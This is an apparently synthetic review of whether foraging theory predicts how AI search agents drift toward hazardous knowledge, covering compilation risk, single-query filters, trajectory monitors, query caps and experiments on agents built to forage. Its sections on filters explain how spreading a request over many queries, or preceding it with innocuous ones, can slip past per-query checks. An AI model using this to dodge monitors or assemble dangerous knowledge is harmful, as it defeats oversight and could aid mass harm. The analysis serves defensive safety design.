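# Foraging models of how AI search agents look for hazardous knowledge

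## Search agents, hazardous knowledge and the question of many queries

Foraging models describe mathematically how an animal chooses a place to feed and when it moves on to the next one. Ecologists developed them to explain how animals get the most energy for their effort. Information scientists later applied the models to people searching for information and called the result information foraging theory. *Information Farming* (2026) summarizes a version in which a website or database is a patch, a cluster of related information whose yield falls as the searcher uses it up. Before opening a source, the searcher guesses what it will yield from cues in its title and snippet, called information scent. According to the marginal value theorem, a result from ecology, the searcher should leave a patch when it yields less than they could expect on average elsewhere.

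A search agent is a language model that writes queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. Like a foraging animal, it moves between sources of uneven richness, so foraging models might describe its behavior. This matters for safety because some of what a persistent agent can find would help someone cause mass harm. Over a long run, an agent's queries may tend to drift from general ones toward specific, operational and more dangerous ones, a pattern called escalation here. Developers could use a model that predicted escalation to decide where in a run to step in. If escalation does not occur, or foraging theory does not predict it, developers who base limits and monitors on the theory may put them in the wrong place.

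### How a search agent works

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, give a compact description of the loop. The model begins with a standing instruction on how to search and with the user's request. At each step it either writes some reasoning and a query, or writes its final answer and stops. After a query, a search engine returns passages, and the software around the model adds them to everything the model has read so far. The next step starts from that longer text. In symbols, the model's input at step t is

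C(t) = (I, x, r(1…t−1), q(1…t−1), D(1…t−1))

where I is the standing instruction, x the request, and r, q and D the reasoning, queries and passages of all earlier steps. A run with T model outputs contains T − 1 searches, and T = 1 means that the model answered from memory. The whole ordered record of queries, results, reasoning and answer is the trajectory.

Suppose a user asks how often the river has flooded a small town since 1900. The agent first searches for the town's name with "flood history" and finds a newspaper feature about two recent floods that also mentions the river gauge by the bridge. The agent infers that the gauge has a record, so it next searches for the gauge's yearly peak levels. It finds a table that starts in 1954 and shows nine more floods. Its third query, for older newspaper reports, turns up one flood, in 1912. The fourth rewords the third and adds nothing. The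 agent then stops and answers that it found twelve floods, with a warning that the record before 1954 is thin.

The running total in this example goes 2, 11, 12, 12. Plotted against the number of queries, it is a gain curve, and foraging theory concerns where on such a curve a searcher should leave or stop. The second query also contained a name from the first result that the user never typed and the model may not have been able to supply on its own. Agents seem to reuse words from earlier results often. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, examined 14.44 million requests to an open research search service and found that, on average, 54% of the new words in an agent's later queries had already appeared in passages retrieved earlier in the session. This overlap does not prove that the agents took the words from those passages.

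The flood search also grew more specific, though nobody involved intended harm. Competent research normally narrows. Escalation therefore requires rising danger as well as narrowing, and each needs its own evidence.

Sessions with more than ten queries were uncommon among the 3.97 million that Ning and colleagues reconstructed. Nearly half had a single query, and about 90% of the others had ten or fewer. Agents searched quickly, with 89% of the gaps between queries under a minute. Agents that run for hours on commercial platforms may behave quite differently.

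### What makes knowledge hazardous

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of an information hazard, which is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The most serious part of that category is hazardous knowledge, which is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as operational details about weapons.

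The hazard of a document depends mostly on who reads it and what they use it for, so we can't simply list the hazardous documents and lock them away. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for protection and attack. Facts about a dangerous pathogen, for example, help both people who design countermeasures and people who would use disease as a weapon. Lewis and colleagues see no "bright lines" around a set of facts that are good only for harm. The hazard also depends on the reader's resources. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, but one person can exploit a flaw in banking software.

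Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers who reported a new type of bacterial toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues recount that withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original finding about antitoxins.

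Developers of AI systems face the same ambiguity with real users. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described five cases of worrying biological research on its service. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that a review of 30 days of activity found about 35 research efforts of potential concern. The people in the published cases were working scientists who had bypassed regional blocks and obscured the purpose of their work, but Anthropic could not be certain that they intended harm.

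*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions a model refuses, describes the resulting choice between refusing broad areas of biology, which loses useful science, and allowing more, which lets some dangerous material through. One way to draw a finer line is to judge how operational an answer is. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of models as information sources, passes an answer if it stays conceptual or defensive and leaves the key implementation steps to the reader. It fails an answer that leaves a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal", which even an incomplete answer can do by narrowing that person's search enough. This rule is workable, but it grades single responses, and a person can make a lot of progress through many answers that each help too little to measure.

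### The collection of scattered facts

In April 2026, several scientists said chatbots had given them advice on biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that some chatbots combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Such a combination can be new even if the information in it is public, as the companies say.

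Officials who handle government secrets have argued for decades over whether to classify compilations of unclassified items. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed the US government to do so if the items together reveal an additional association or relationship that merits secrecy. Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, had argued against this in most cases in *Classification of Compilations of Information*. Quist reasoned that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing all of them does no damage either, and that if a compilation does expose a secret, one of the items should have been classified earlier. Quist also argued that an adversary can collect public items without help.

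A 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin, quoted by Quist, describes shipping records that each show a trivial quantity but together show a significant total. The bulletin's remedy was to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble the total. That works for an agency that holds the records, but nobody can classify a page that has already been on the open web for ten years.

Whether adversaries can do their own collecting depends on who they are. Quist has classifiers assume that every reader is an expert who already knows all the related public material, which is sensible if the reader works for a rival state. Lewis and colleagues consider large numbers of unsophisticated actors, who may be unable to reach even an easily rediscovered insight alone. A search agent could find it for them. Quist makes an exception for compilations to which an expert has added "substantive value",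 for example by picking out the reliable items or commenting on their accuracy. A search agent does much the same between queries when it selects, discards and comments on what it has found.

Lewis and colleagues argue that when a harmful project needs many pieces of information, each piece matters less the more of the others remain unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill of carrying out a technique, which people often do not write down. An agent could therefore gather every easy piece and leave its user about as far from the goal as before. The same argument implies that the danger of a query depends on what the searcher already has, so the same query can be much more dangerous at step 40 than at step 2.

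Collections also grow outside any single run. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits citations to hazardous material that is already public, on the grounds that each new link makes the details a little easier for everyone to find.

### Why a filter on single messages can miss the pattern

If a filter gives each query a risk score and blocks those above a threshold, every query in a run can pass even when the retrieved passages together contain information the filter would have blocked had it been requested in a single query. Lowering the threshold would also block queries from students, journalists and working scientists, which receive the same scores.

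Quist describes a US court case from the early 1980s that raised the same problem with paper records. A newspaper reporter had asked the Army for the resource ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified, but the Army refused the request, arguing that the full set was a different matter. The trial court was not persuaded, because different people could request the ratings one at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such a series of requests at a very early stage, and in 1982 an appeals court ruled in its favor. The Army's reply holds only if someone is watching the series. For search agents, that is the job of a trajectory-level monitor, which judges a run as a whole.

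Some experimental evidence suggests that filters on single queries do little, but it has limited bearing on the problem of many queries. Zhan and colleagues tested a small model, fine-tuned for search, on 313 harmful instructions, and it gave harmful answers to 36.3% of them. Skipping every search whose query a second model judged unsafe lowered the rate to 31.1%, while removing unsafe documents from the results lowered it to 35.2%. But the model could make at most three searches, in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which leaves little room for a pattern spread over many queries. The filters also did poorly at least partly because the model could write harmful answers even from safe passages.

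Earlier queries can also make a suspicious query look harmless. A question about how a town's flood wall failed might look worrying on its own, but looks ordinary after three queries about the history of the river.

### The decisions at stake

Developers have to decide how many queries to allow, what a monitor should read and how to measure uplift. The shape of the gain curve bears directly on the first decision. In the flood example, an agent capped at two queries would still have found eleven of the twelve floods. If hazardous searches also find most of what they need that early, a cap prevents little. If the hardest piece tends to come late, a cap could prevent much more, but it would also cut off long, honest research.

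A monitor could examine single queries, queries with the passages they return, both of these plus the model's reasoning, or several runs from one account. Examining more material provides more context, but it costs more money and intrudes more on privacy. Whether the extra context justifies this depends partly on whether dangerous runs follow a recognizable pattern that harmless ones don't.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the ordinary resources used for comparison. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the word for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. The result depends heavily on the comparison. When companies reply that the information is already public, they are making a claim about what people can do with an ordinary search engine. Testing a model on single questions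 without a search tool would not settle that claim, because it leaves out the work of collecting the information.

### The state of the evidence

As of December 2026, searches of preprints and the open web had found no study that fits a foraging model to an AI agent's search for hazardous knowledge. These searches did not cover the literature on human offenders.

Foraging models of harmless agent search exist. *PatchScout* (2026) describes an agent that collects web pages on a theme. The agent estimates the chance that each unopened link leads to a relevant page, and it leaves a patch when the expected gain from the next few steps falls below a reference level, such as the average productivity of earlier patches. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a web agent in similar terms, with a scent score that helps decide between searching and browsing and a list of dead ends to avoid. The designers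 wrote the foraging rule into both systems. These systems show that such a rule can run an agent, but they do not establish that an ordinary language model behaves like a forager when it searches without such a rule built in.

Research on unsafe search has developed separately. Zhan and colleagues found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, but they did not model when an agent leaves a source or whether its queries escalate. Ning and colleagues' logs show how queries change over a session, but they are not labelled for danger or success. The closest work to a mathematical account of escalation is *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), which relates its equations to tests of ten chatbots. Those tests were conversations in which the testers had planned four stages of escalation in advance, so they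 did not examine agents that escalate on their own because of what they have just read.

A direct test would need long runs on dangerous subjects, with each query scored for how specific and harmful it was. Publishing those runs would spread hazardous knowledge, which may be partly why nobody seems to have done such a test.

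## Foraging theory and how well it predicts animals and people

Foraging theory deals with problems such as when a hummingbird should leave a flower. Pyke (2019) explains in *Optimal Foraging Theory* that the bird gets nectar quickly from a fresh flower, but the rest becomes harder to reach as it drinks. Eventually the bird would do better elsewhere, but flying there takes time and energy, so it shouldn't leave as soon as the nectar starts to slow. Ecologists had been working on optimal diets since 1966, and in the 1970s Eric Charnov solved the problem of when to leave with a short piece of mathematics.

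### Charnov's theorem

The marginal value theorem, which Charnov published in 1976, gives the best moment to leave. If all patches are identical, the forager should leave at the time t that satisfies

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

Here t is the time since the forager entered the patch, g(t) is its total gain from the patch by then, and g′(t) is the slope of the gain curve, or the current rate of gain. T is the switching cost, the time it takes to find and enter the next patch. The right side divides the gain from one patch by the total time spent on it, including travel. This is the forager's average rate of gain over a long series of identical patches.

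A forager's average rate behaves like a student's average grade, which rises with each new grade above it and falls with each one below it. Staying a little longer raises the forager's average as long as its current rate is above that average, and lowers it once the current rate drops below. The average is therefore highest when the two rates are equal.

Suppose someone is collecting facts about the history of lighthouses, and every source follows the gain curve g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/5)), where t counts queries. Each source holds ten facts. The first query turns up 1.8 of them on average, the fifth adds 0.8 and the tenth only 0.3. Putting this curve into the theorem and rearranging gives

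e^(t/5) = 1 + (t + T)/5

which we can solve by trial and error. If switching costs 2 queries, the searcher should leave after about 3.9 queries, with 5.4 facts. If switching costs 10, the searcher should stay for about 7.5 queries and leave with 7.8 facts. The average drops from 0.92 facts per query to 0.44, because more than half of all queries now go into reaching the next source.

The optimum of 3.9 queries isn't a whole number, but leaving after 4 gives practically the same average. Staying for 5.6 queries, more than 40% too long, would lower the average by only about 3%. Large errors in timing can therefore have little effect on the average, which matters for judging how well real foragers do.

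If every source held twenty facts instead of ten, both sides of the theorem's equation would double and the best leaving time would stay the same. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) prove this for any identical patches in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*. Many experimenters had tested the theorem by checking whether animals stay longer where there is more food, which it does not predict in this case. When patches differ, the same rule applies with the average for the whole habitat, and the forager should skip some patches entirely. Calcagno and colleagues also show that improving one kind of patch shortens the best stay in all the others. A better search engine should therefore make people leave each website sooner.

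The theorem assumes that the forager is maximizing its long-run average rate of gain, that it already knows this average, and that it meets patches one at a time, at random, and never returns to them. Search agents may violate all of these assumptions. An agent usually has one question to answer and stops when it judges the question answered. It can return to a site it has left. Different sites often contain the same facts, so reading one leaves less to find in the others.

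### Rules a forager could follow

Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, points to a more practical difficulty. Food usually comes in separate items, so a real forager's gain rises in steps and has zero slope between them. Theorists avoid this by using expected gain, but a forager can't observe that. It needs a rule based on something it can observe, such as how many items it has found or how long ago it found the last one.

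Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Fishing for the Right Words*, list the rules that biologists have proposed, with the conditions to which each is suited:

| Rule | When the forager leaves | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | After a set number of finds | Every patch holds the same number of items |
| Fixed time | After a set time, whatever it has found | Items lie at random across patches |
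| Decremental | When its tendency to stay runs out; each find lowers it | Patches are more alike than chance would make them |
| Incremental | When its tendency to stay runs out; each find raises it | A few patches hold most of the items |
| Giving-up time | After a set gap without a find | A few patches hold most of the items |

A find can therefore be a reason to leave a patch sooner or to stay longer. If all patches start out alike, it means one fewer item is left, but if patches vary a lot, it suggests that this patch is one of the good ones. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's model (*Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, 2026), counting finds works best when patches are similar, and timing the gaps between finds works better once the richness of patches varies by more than about a quarter.

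Using this kind of evidence can make foraging much faster. In one of Green's calculated examples, a forager that ignored its experience in a patch gathered food 43% more slowly than the best possible forager. One that used its finds but treated large and small patches alike was only about 1% slower than the best.

Green also notes that quite different arrangements of food can produce the same gain curve but require different rules for leaving. We therefore can't infer how an agent decides to leave from its average gain curve. An agent that always runs four queries on a site before moving on could match Charnov's theorem by luck in the lighthouse example, but it would still run four if switching sites took five times as much effort.

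### What to take and what to ignore

The other classic model concerns diet. A forager keeps coming across items of different quality, and each item takes time to handle: a bird has to crack a seed, and a researcher has to read a document. Suppose the forager needs S minutes of searching, on average, to find an item of the best kind, which gives a gain of e₁ and takes h₁ minutes to handle. If it takes only these items, its rate of gain is e₁/(S + h₁). It should also accept a poorer kind, with gain e₂ and handling time h₂, only if

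e₂/h₂ > e₁/(S + h₁)

A poorer item is worth taking only if it yields more per minute of handling than the forager would gain per minute by skipping it and looking for something better.

For the lighthouse researcher, the best items might be official reports, which each contain six facts, take six minutes to find and take three minutes to read. Reading only reports yields 6/(6 + 3), or about 0.67 facts per minute. A newspaper story with one fact that takes two minutes to read yields only 0.5 facts per minute, so the researcher should skip it. If reports took fifteen minutes to find, reading only reports would yield about 0.33 facts per minute, and the stories would be worth reading.

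It also follows, less obviously, that the researcher should read either every newspaper story or none, and that how common the stories are makes no difference to which. Green reports that tests have confirmed many times that foragers prefer the most profitable food, but that animals often take some items of a poorer kind and leave others. Green blames the failure of the all-or-nothing prediction on the assumption that a forager can tell kinds of food apart instantly and without mistakes.

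### From food to information

In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) applied these ideas to people who work with information. Their patch models cover how people divide their time between patches, and how they filter and enrich a patch to make it more productive. Their diet models cover which items people choose to pursue, and their scent models cover how people pick up scent. They also built ACT-IF, a computer simulation of a person using a complex information system.

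The term "scent" is almost literal for the wasps Wilke and colleagues describe, which lay their eggs in caterpillars. A wasp can estimate roughly how many caterpillars are in a patch from a chemical they give off, and the stronger the chemical, the longer the wasp is inclined to stay at first. Pirolli suggests that the words in a link play the same role for a web user.

Models of web users generally compute scent from statistics on which words occur together. A common measure compares how often two words share a page with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose that in a collection of a million pages, "flood" appears on 2,000 and "gauge" on 1,000. They would share 2 pages by chance. If they share 200, the ratio is 100, and the pair's score is the natural logarithm of that, 4.6. Suppose also that "recipe" appears on 20,000 pages and shares only 4 of them with "flood", when chance would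 give 40. That pair's score is −2.3. A link's scent is the sum of the scores for every pairing of a word in the user's goal with a word in the link. The simulated user tends to follow the links with the strongest scent, and leaves the site when the best remaining link has a lower expected value than going elsewhere.

Measuring gain is the weakest part of the analogy between food and information. A hummingbird always needs energy, and researchers can measure nectar. The value of a fact depends on what the searcher wants it for, and a fact is worth little to a searcher who has already found it. Agents such as PatchScout and InForage have foraging ideas built into their rules or training, so their designers can define gain. For an ordinary language model, researchers have to infer what counts as gain from the model's instructions and behavior.

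*Information Farming* argues that foraging is becoming an outdated model of how people find information. Someone who asks an AI system for a finished overview, and then has it expand, trim and correct the result, behaves more like a farmer than a gatherer. This seems right about the user. But when the system searches the web to write the overview, it visits the patches in the user's place, so the farming analogy doesn't weaken the case for studying agents as foragers.

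### Tests on animals

In early experiments, researchers at Oxford set up artificial patches of food in aviaries and timed how long birds stayed in each. Pyke reports that, as the theory predicted, the birds spent less time per patch when the aviary as a whole was richer and more when travel between patches took longer. In Cowie's 1977 experiment with great tits, the average stays were also close to the predicted number of seconds once Cowie accounted for the energy the birds used in travelling.

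Exact predictions have done much worse since. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed experiments that compared how long animals stayed in a patch with how long the theorem predicts. The stays differed from the prediction in 23 of 26 studies. The animals mostly stayed too long in 19 of these, left too early in two, and erred in both directions in the other two. The results of seven further studies did not fit the theorem either, but Nonacs could not tell whether the animals had stayed too long or left too early. The table gives some of the results.

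| Animal | How its stays compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| Starling (1994 experiment) | As predicted in 11 of 12 birds |
| Guinea pig | As predicted in 12 trials, too long in 6 |
| Bluegill, a freshwater fish | 4% to 157% too long on average |
| Great tit (Cowie) | Some too short, more of them too long |
| Great tit (1984 experiment) | Too short in rich patches, too long in poor ones |
| Pigeon (1987 experiment) | Too long everywhere, and more so in better patches |
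| Dung fly (time spent with each mate) | 14% too short |

Pyke counts Cowie's study of great tits as a success, while Nonacs's survey reports that the birds tended to stay longer than predicted. Both can be correct, because the average may be close to the prediction even when most of the deviations are in the same direction.

Animals tend to stay in patches longer than the theorem predicts, whereas if it were merely imprecise, they would leave too early about as often as too late. Nonacs concluded that the theorem omits something that keeps animals in place, and simulated foragers that had to avoid predators and starvation as well as collect food. In the simulation, every move between patches carried a 5% risk of death, and the danger within a patch fell the longer a forager stayed there without meeting a predator. Under these conditions, staying longer than the theorem predicts was consistently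 the best strategy. In an experiment with blue jays, birds that had eaten beforehand overstayed even more, which suggests that an animal's condition also matters.

None of this applies to a language model, which faces no predators when it moves between websites. If agents turn out to stay too long at a source, the reason must be something else, such as uncertainty about what other sources would offer.

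Mistakes can reduce a forager's intake only slightly. Green reanalyzed an experiment by Lima in which wild downy woodpeckers searched 60 artificial trees, each with 24 covered holes. In the case Green worked through, 40% of the trees had pieces of sunflower seed in 12 holes and the rest were empty. A bird's best strategy was to try three holes, leave if all were empty, and otherwise search the whole tree. Real birds varied a lot in how many empty holes they tried before giving up, but on average they found 0.286 pieces in the time it takes to search one hole, 3.2% less than the best possible 0.295. A bird that always searched every hole would have found 0.171.

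Nonacs correctly counts Lima's woodpeckers among the animals that stayed too long, but they still collected nearly all the food they could have. The theory therefore failed to predict when the birds would leave, but came close to predicting how much food they would collect. Developers who plan to watch search agents may care about both, and they can't assume that a theory that predicts the total well will also predict the timing well.

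### Tests on people

Wilke and colleagues had 60 German speakers make words out of random nine-letter sequences. Each sequence acted as a patch, because the easy words came first and later ones took longer to find. Participants earned €0.20 per word on top of a fixed fee. They could ask for a new sequence at any time, but had to wait 25 seconds for it and could not go back to an old one. The session lasted up to an hour, and the researchers left the first 20 minutes out of the analysis because people were still learning.

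Participants stayed with a sequence for 138 seconds at the median and found four words. Wilke and colleagues calculated how each person would have done by leaving every sequence earlier. Leaving after about 70% of the actual time would have given them 10% more words per minute, and 50 of the 60 would have improved their rate. People also stayed too long in an earlier experiment by the same group, in which they fished in virtual ponds. The method is biased because the records can only be used to test earlier exits, so it could not have detected anyone leaving too early. Still, if people had timed their exits well, leaving earlier would not have increased their words per minute.

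In the experiment, someone who had gone 30 seconds without finding a word was 2.5 times as likely to switch sequences at that moment as someone who had gone 5 seconds. Each word found delayed the switch by about 13 seconds, as an incremental rule predicts. Participants also used something like scent. They stayed longer with sequences made of common letters, which contain more words, apparently because they had learned to recognize such sequences. Twenty minutes into the session, given equal success so far, they were hardly more likely to leave a sequence with poor letters than one with good letters, but after 50 minutes they were 2.6 times as likely.

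Half of the participants had sequences of similar difficulty, and the other half had a mixture of easy and hard ones. In theory, a find should be a stronger reason to stay with a sequence in the mixed group, where it shows that the sequence is a good one. But the two groups used nearly the same rule, with at most a small difference in the expected direction. They seem to have applied a reasonable general-purpose habit in both cases. The wait for switching was always 25 seconds, so the experiment could not show whether people stay longer when switching takes longer.

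Studies of web users provide broader but less precise support. *Information Farming* cites work on browsing, query reformulation and professional search as evidence that information foraging theory explains how people search, but it doesn't report how accurate the theory's predictions were. Almost any theory of search would predict that people click on links whose words match their goal, so a much stronger test is whether they leave a website at the right moment. Wilke and colleagues wrote in 2009 that psychologists had done almost no research on the rules people use to decide when to leave a patch, and that Pirolli had not specified an exact rule for web users.

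Criminologists have also borrowed from foraging theory, and their work is the closest human parallel to a search with harmful aims. Pyke mentions a 2004 study by Johnson and Bowers of how burglaries cluster in space and time, and a 2011 study by Pires and Clarke of parrot poaching in Bolivia. A burglar who has just robbed a house knows something about the houses next door, so those take less effort to rob until the easy ones are gone or the neighbors are on guard. That would produce bursts of burglary that move from area to area. But bursts could also occur if several burglars separately discover that one street has bad locks. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow individual burglars and know what each attempt yielded, including failed attempts. Police records rarely contain this information. Pyke presents both studies as applications of the theory, not tests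 of it, and they are weak evidence that offenders time their moves as Charnov's theorem requires.

### Whether the theory can fit anything

In 1987 the biologists Pierce and Ollason published a paper that called optimal foraging theory a complete waste of time. One complaint in this debate is that the theory can't be proved wrong. If an animal stays too long at a patch of food, a theorist can add predators to the model. If it eats the wrong food, the theorist can suggest that it needed a particular nutrient. With enough freedom to choose the animal's aims and circumstances, a theorist can make almost any behavior optimal.

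Pyke replies that revising a model's assumptions after a failed prediction is normal science, and that the revised foraging models have generally fitted much better. This only partly answers the criticism, because a model with more adjustable parts will usually fit better whether or not it is true. Green replies more carefully that biologists who test a foraging model assume that animals are optimal and test whether they have understood the animal's situation. Green also thinks the two camps have been arguing about different things, with supporters pointing to general predictions that came true and critics to specific ones that failed. Green finds it neither surprising nor very informative that animals prefer the most profitable food.

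Dunning (1988), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, examined studies of how birds choose patches and found that virtually every assumption considered had failed in at least some of them. When a model's assumptions aren't met, a failed prediction may be due to the experiment rather than the model.

A different response has been to drop the assumption that the forager knows its environment. Eliassen (2009) notes that classic models such as Charnov's often don't explain how a forager could arrive at the best behavior. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, treat leaving as a problem of statistical inference. In their simplest case there are only rich and poor patches, which don't run down, and the forager keeps a running score of the evidence that it is in a rich one:

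y(t) = K ln(λ_H/λ_L) − (λ_H − λ_L)t + ln(p_H/p_L)

K is the number of finds so far, λ_H and λ_L are the average rates of finds in rich and poor patches, and p_H and p_L are the proportions of rich and poor patches in the environment. The score rises with each find and falls between finds. The forager leaves when the score drops below a threshold.

Suppose rich websites give an average of one useful fact per query, poor ones give one in four queries, and the two are equally common. Each find then adds 1.39 to the score and each query subtracts 0.75. After three queries with no finds, the score is −2.25, so the odds are about nine to one that the site is poor. A searcher who already knew the site was poor would leave at once, but one who has to find out uses three queries to do so and will sometimes abandon a rich site after an unlucky start.

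With this approach, Kilpatrick and colleagues show that even an ideal forager will tend to stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early if it is very unsure how much food a patch holds. Some of the animals in Nonacs's survey fit this pattern. The great tits in the 1984 experiment made both errors, and rats in another study overused bad patches and underused good ones. The pigeons in the 1987 study instead overstayed most in the better patches. Uncertainty probably explains part of the overstaying, and hunger or danger may explain some of the rest.

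In Kilpatrick and El Hady's newer model, the forager has to learn how rich the patches are and how common each kind is while it feeds. By staying in a patch, it can judge how much the patch held at the start from how quickly finds slow down. To learn what share of patches are rich, it has to visit many patches, so a forager that wants this knowledge should leave even rich ones early. Kilpatrick and El Hady also cite laboratory work in which overstaying resulted from sensible inference about hidden patch types rather than from a failure to optimize.

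These models derive the deviations from stated assumptions, which counters the criticism that foraging theorists make up excuses. It only partly counters the criticism that the theory is too flexible, because a forager that leaves a rich patch early may be unsure of its quality or may be exploring, and an observer who sees only the departure can't tell which. With AI agents, unlike birds, researchers can write the agent's goal, decide what each source contains and set the penalty for switching, so they can work out the best leaving time before the run begins. If the agent then leaves at some other time, they can't explain the difference by assuming an unseen danger, such as predators.

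### Four predictions for search agents

Given this record, we should trust the theory more to predict the direction of an effect than its size. Four predictions about agents follow from the theory, some more directly than others.

Foraging theory predicts that searchers will borrow words from promising results for their next queries. A result with strong scent supplies new words that tend to occur near what the searcher wants. Searching with them can build a better patch, which Pirolli and Card would call enrichment. But borrowing alone would be weak evidence of foraging, since a language model may repeat words simply because they are recent. For the theory to hold, an agent must borrow more from results that look useful for its goal than from equally recent results that don't.

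The yield of a source should fall as the agent uses it, and the agent should then switch to another. The yield would fall even if the agent chose its queries badly, so the agent counts as a forager because of how it responds to the fall. An agent that follows Charnov's theorem should leave a source when its latest queries yield about as much as its average over the whole run. An agent that always leaves after a set number of queries would look similar until it was given a much richer or poorer source.

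Yield can be hard to measure when pieces of information are useful only together. Lewis and colleagues point out that the last missing piece of a harmful project may be worth more than all the earlier ones, and the same applies to any puzzle. The number of new facts per query may then fall while the value of the next one rises, so an agent that needs the complete set has good reason to continue through a long run of queries that find nothing new. Kilpatrick and colleagues describe something related in foragers that can return to partly used patches. If such a forager aims to empty the whole environment as fast as possible, it should try to exhaust each patch before leaving.

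If switching sources takes more time or queries, agents should stay longer with each source. This prediction follows from Charnov's theorem whenever the gain curve stays the same, and it has the best record in animals. In the lighthouse example, raising the number of queries needed per switch from 2 to 10 nearly doubled the best stay. Real agents may well show a smaller or larger change. The prediction matters in practice because developers can change how hard it is to search, for example with delays and query caps.

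The prediction most relevant to safety is that a search will move toward dangerous specifics only if they count as gain for the agent's goal. This is an interpretation of the theory, not a finding. It follows from the equations, which include gain, time and cost but not how specific or dangerous an item is. In the diet model, an item that adds nothing to the goal has zero gain, so the forager should ignore it however often it turns up. An agent asked when a town flooded has no reason to study the construction drawings of the flood wall, but if the user asks why the wall failed, the drawings become some of the best items available.

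Under the diet model, a forager should become less choosy as the best items become rare, and accept items it passed over before. An agent that has used up the good sources on a broad subject should therefore widen its search to weaker and less relevant ones. To explain a search that steadily narrows instead, we have to add the assumption that the goal requires detail the general sources lack.

Much then depends on where an agent's goal comes from. If a user wants operational instructions, operational details become valuable, and a foraging agent that accepts the task should focus more on them as the general material runs out. Training may also matter. If it has rewarded a model for thorough and detailed answers, specifics might count as gain even when the user asked for an overview, and the agent could drift toward them without anyone intending it. An experimenter could check this by giving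 agents the same starting sources and different goals. If agents with a general goal searched for equally specific material as agents with a detailed one, either the stated goal would not reliably show what the agents treat as gain, or something other than foraging would be driving the search.

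## Controlled experiments on when AI agents switch and stop

Some developers have written foraging rules into search agents or rewarded agents for foraging well. Other researchers compare the choices of unmodified agents with the theory. So far, foraging theory has worked well for designing search agents, but it describes the behavior of unmodified ones rather poorly.

### Agents designed to forage

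Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, used foraging theory to design a reward for a search agent called InForage. They trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. For a run of T steps, counting the final answer as a step, the score was

R = β^(T−2) × (A + αG)

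A measures whether the answer was correct, and G is the share of the necessary documents that the agent found. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to finding evidence, and β shrinks the score for every step beyond one search and one answer. A run can therefore receive partial credit for finding the right documents even if its answer is wrong.

If β were 0.9, another search would be worthwhile only if it raised the expected value of A + αG by more than about 11%. This gives an agent a reason to continue when it has found little and to stop when it already has most of the evidence. InForage's reward therefore compares the next gain with what the run has already collected, whereas Charnov's theorem compares it with the average for the whole environment.

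Qian and Liu needed to know which documents each question required, so they had annotators start from a fact, search the web and record the pages they used. After 500 such examples, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, generated 20,000 more. All the pages dated from the first three months of 2025, so the model was unlikely to have memorized them.

On eight sets of questions, InForage gave exactly the right answer 41.0% of the time on average. The best competitor, a version of the agent Search-R1 trained with rewards only for correct answers, averaged 35.6%. InForage's average is slightly inflated because one of the eight sets consisted of questions like those Qian and Liu had built for its training. But InForage still led by 1.8 to 5.9 points on the five sets it had not trained on.

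Removing the reward for evidence lowered accuracy across the sets. Removing the penalty for long runs also lowered it, except on the specially built web questions, which each combined at least four pieces of information. Those questions may require long searches, in which case no single penalty per step suits every question. The study measured answers and did not record when the agent left a source, so it shows that a foraging-inspired reward helps, but not that the agent follows a foraging rule.

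*PatchScout*, by Michael West and Eduard Dragut, tests switching more directly. Its agents all run on the 2025 model DeepSeek-V3.1. They collect web pages on a theme and can open up to 10,000 pages per run. West and Dragut chose four harmless themes with existing lists of targets so they could measure coverage, the share of the list that a run found. They compared two cruder policies, never switching and switching after every 50 pages, with five rules based on what the agent finds or expects to find. They also ran three deep-research agents, which search the web and write a report.

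| Theme | Targets on the list | Never switches | Switches every 50 pages | Best responsive rule | Best deep-research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US four-year universities | 1,928 | 1.7% | 16.1% | 20.3% | 1.8% |
| Job pages of Fortune 500 companies | 500 | 3.0% | 18.4% | 24.6% | 15.0% |
| Accredited US law schools | 197 | 1.0% | 72.6% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| University autism support programs | 133 | 1.5% | 30.8% | 39.1% | 17.3% |

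The deep-research agents had no page budget and stopped when they had written their reports, so their results aren't directly comparable with PatchScout's. For one of them, the open-source DeepResearcher, West and Dragut cut PatchScout's runs to the amount of text DeepResearcher had processed. The best version of PatchScout still matched or beat DeepResearcher on every theme.

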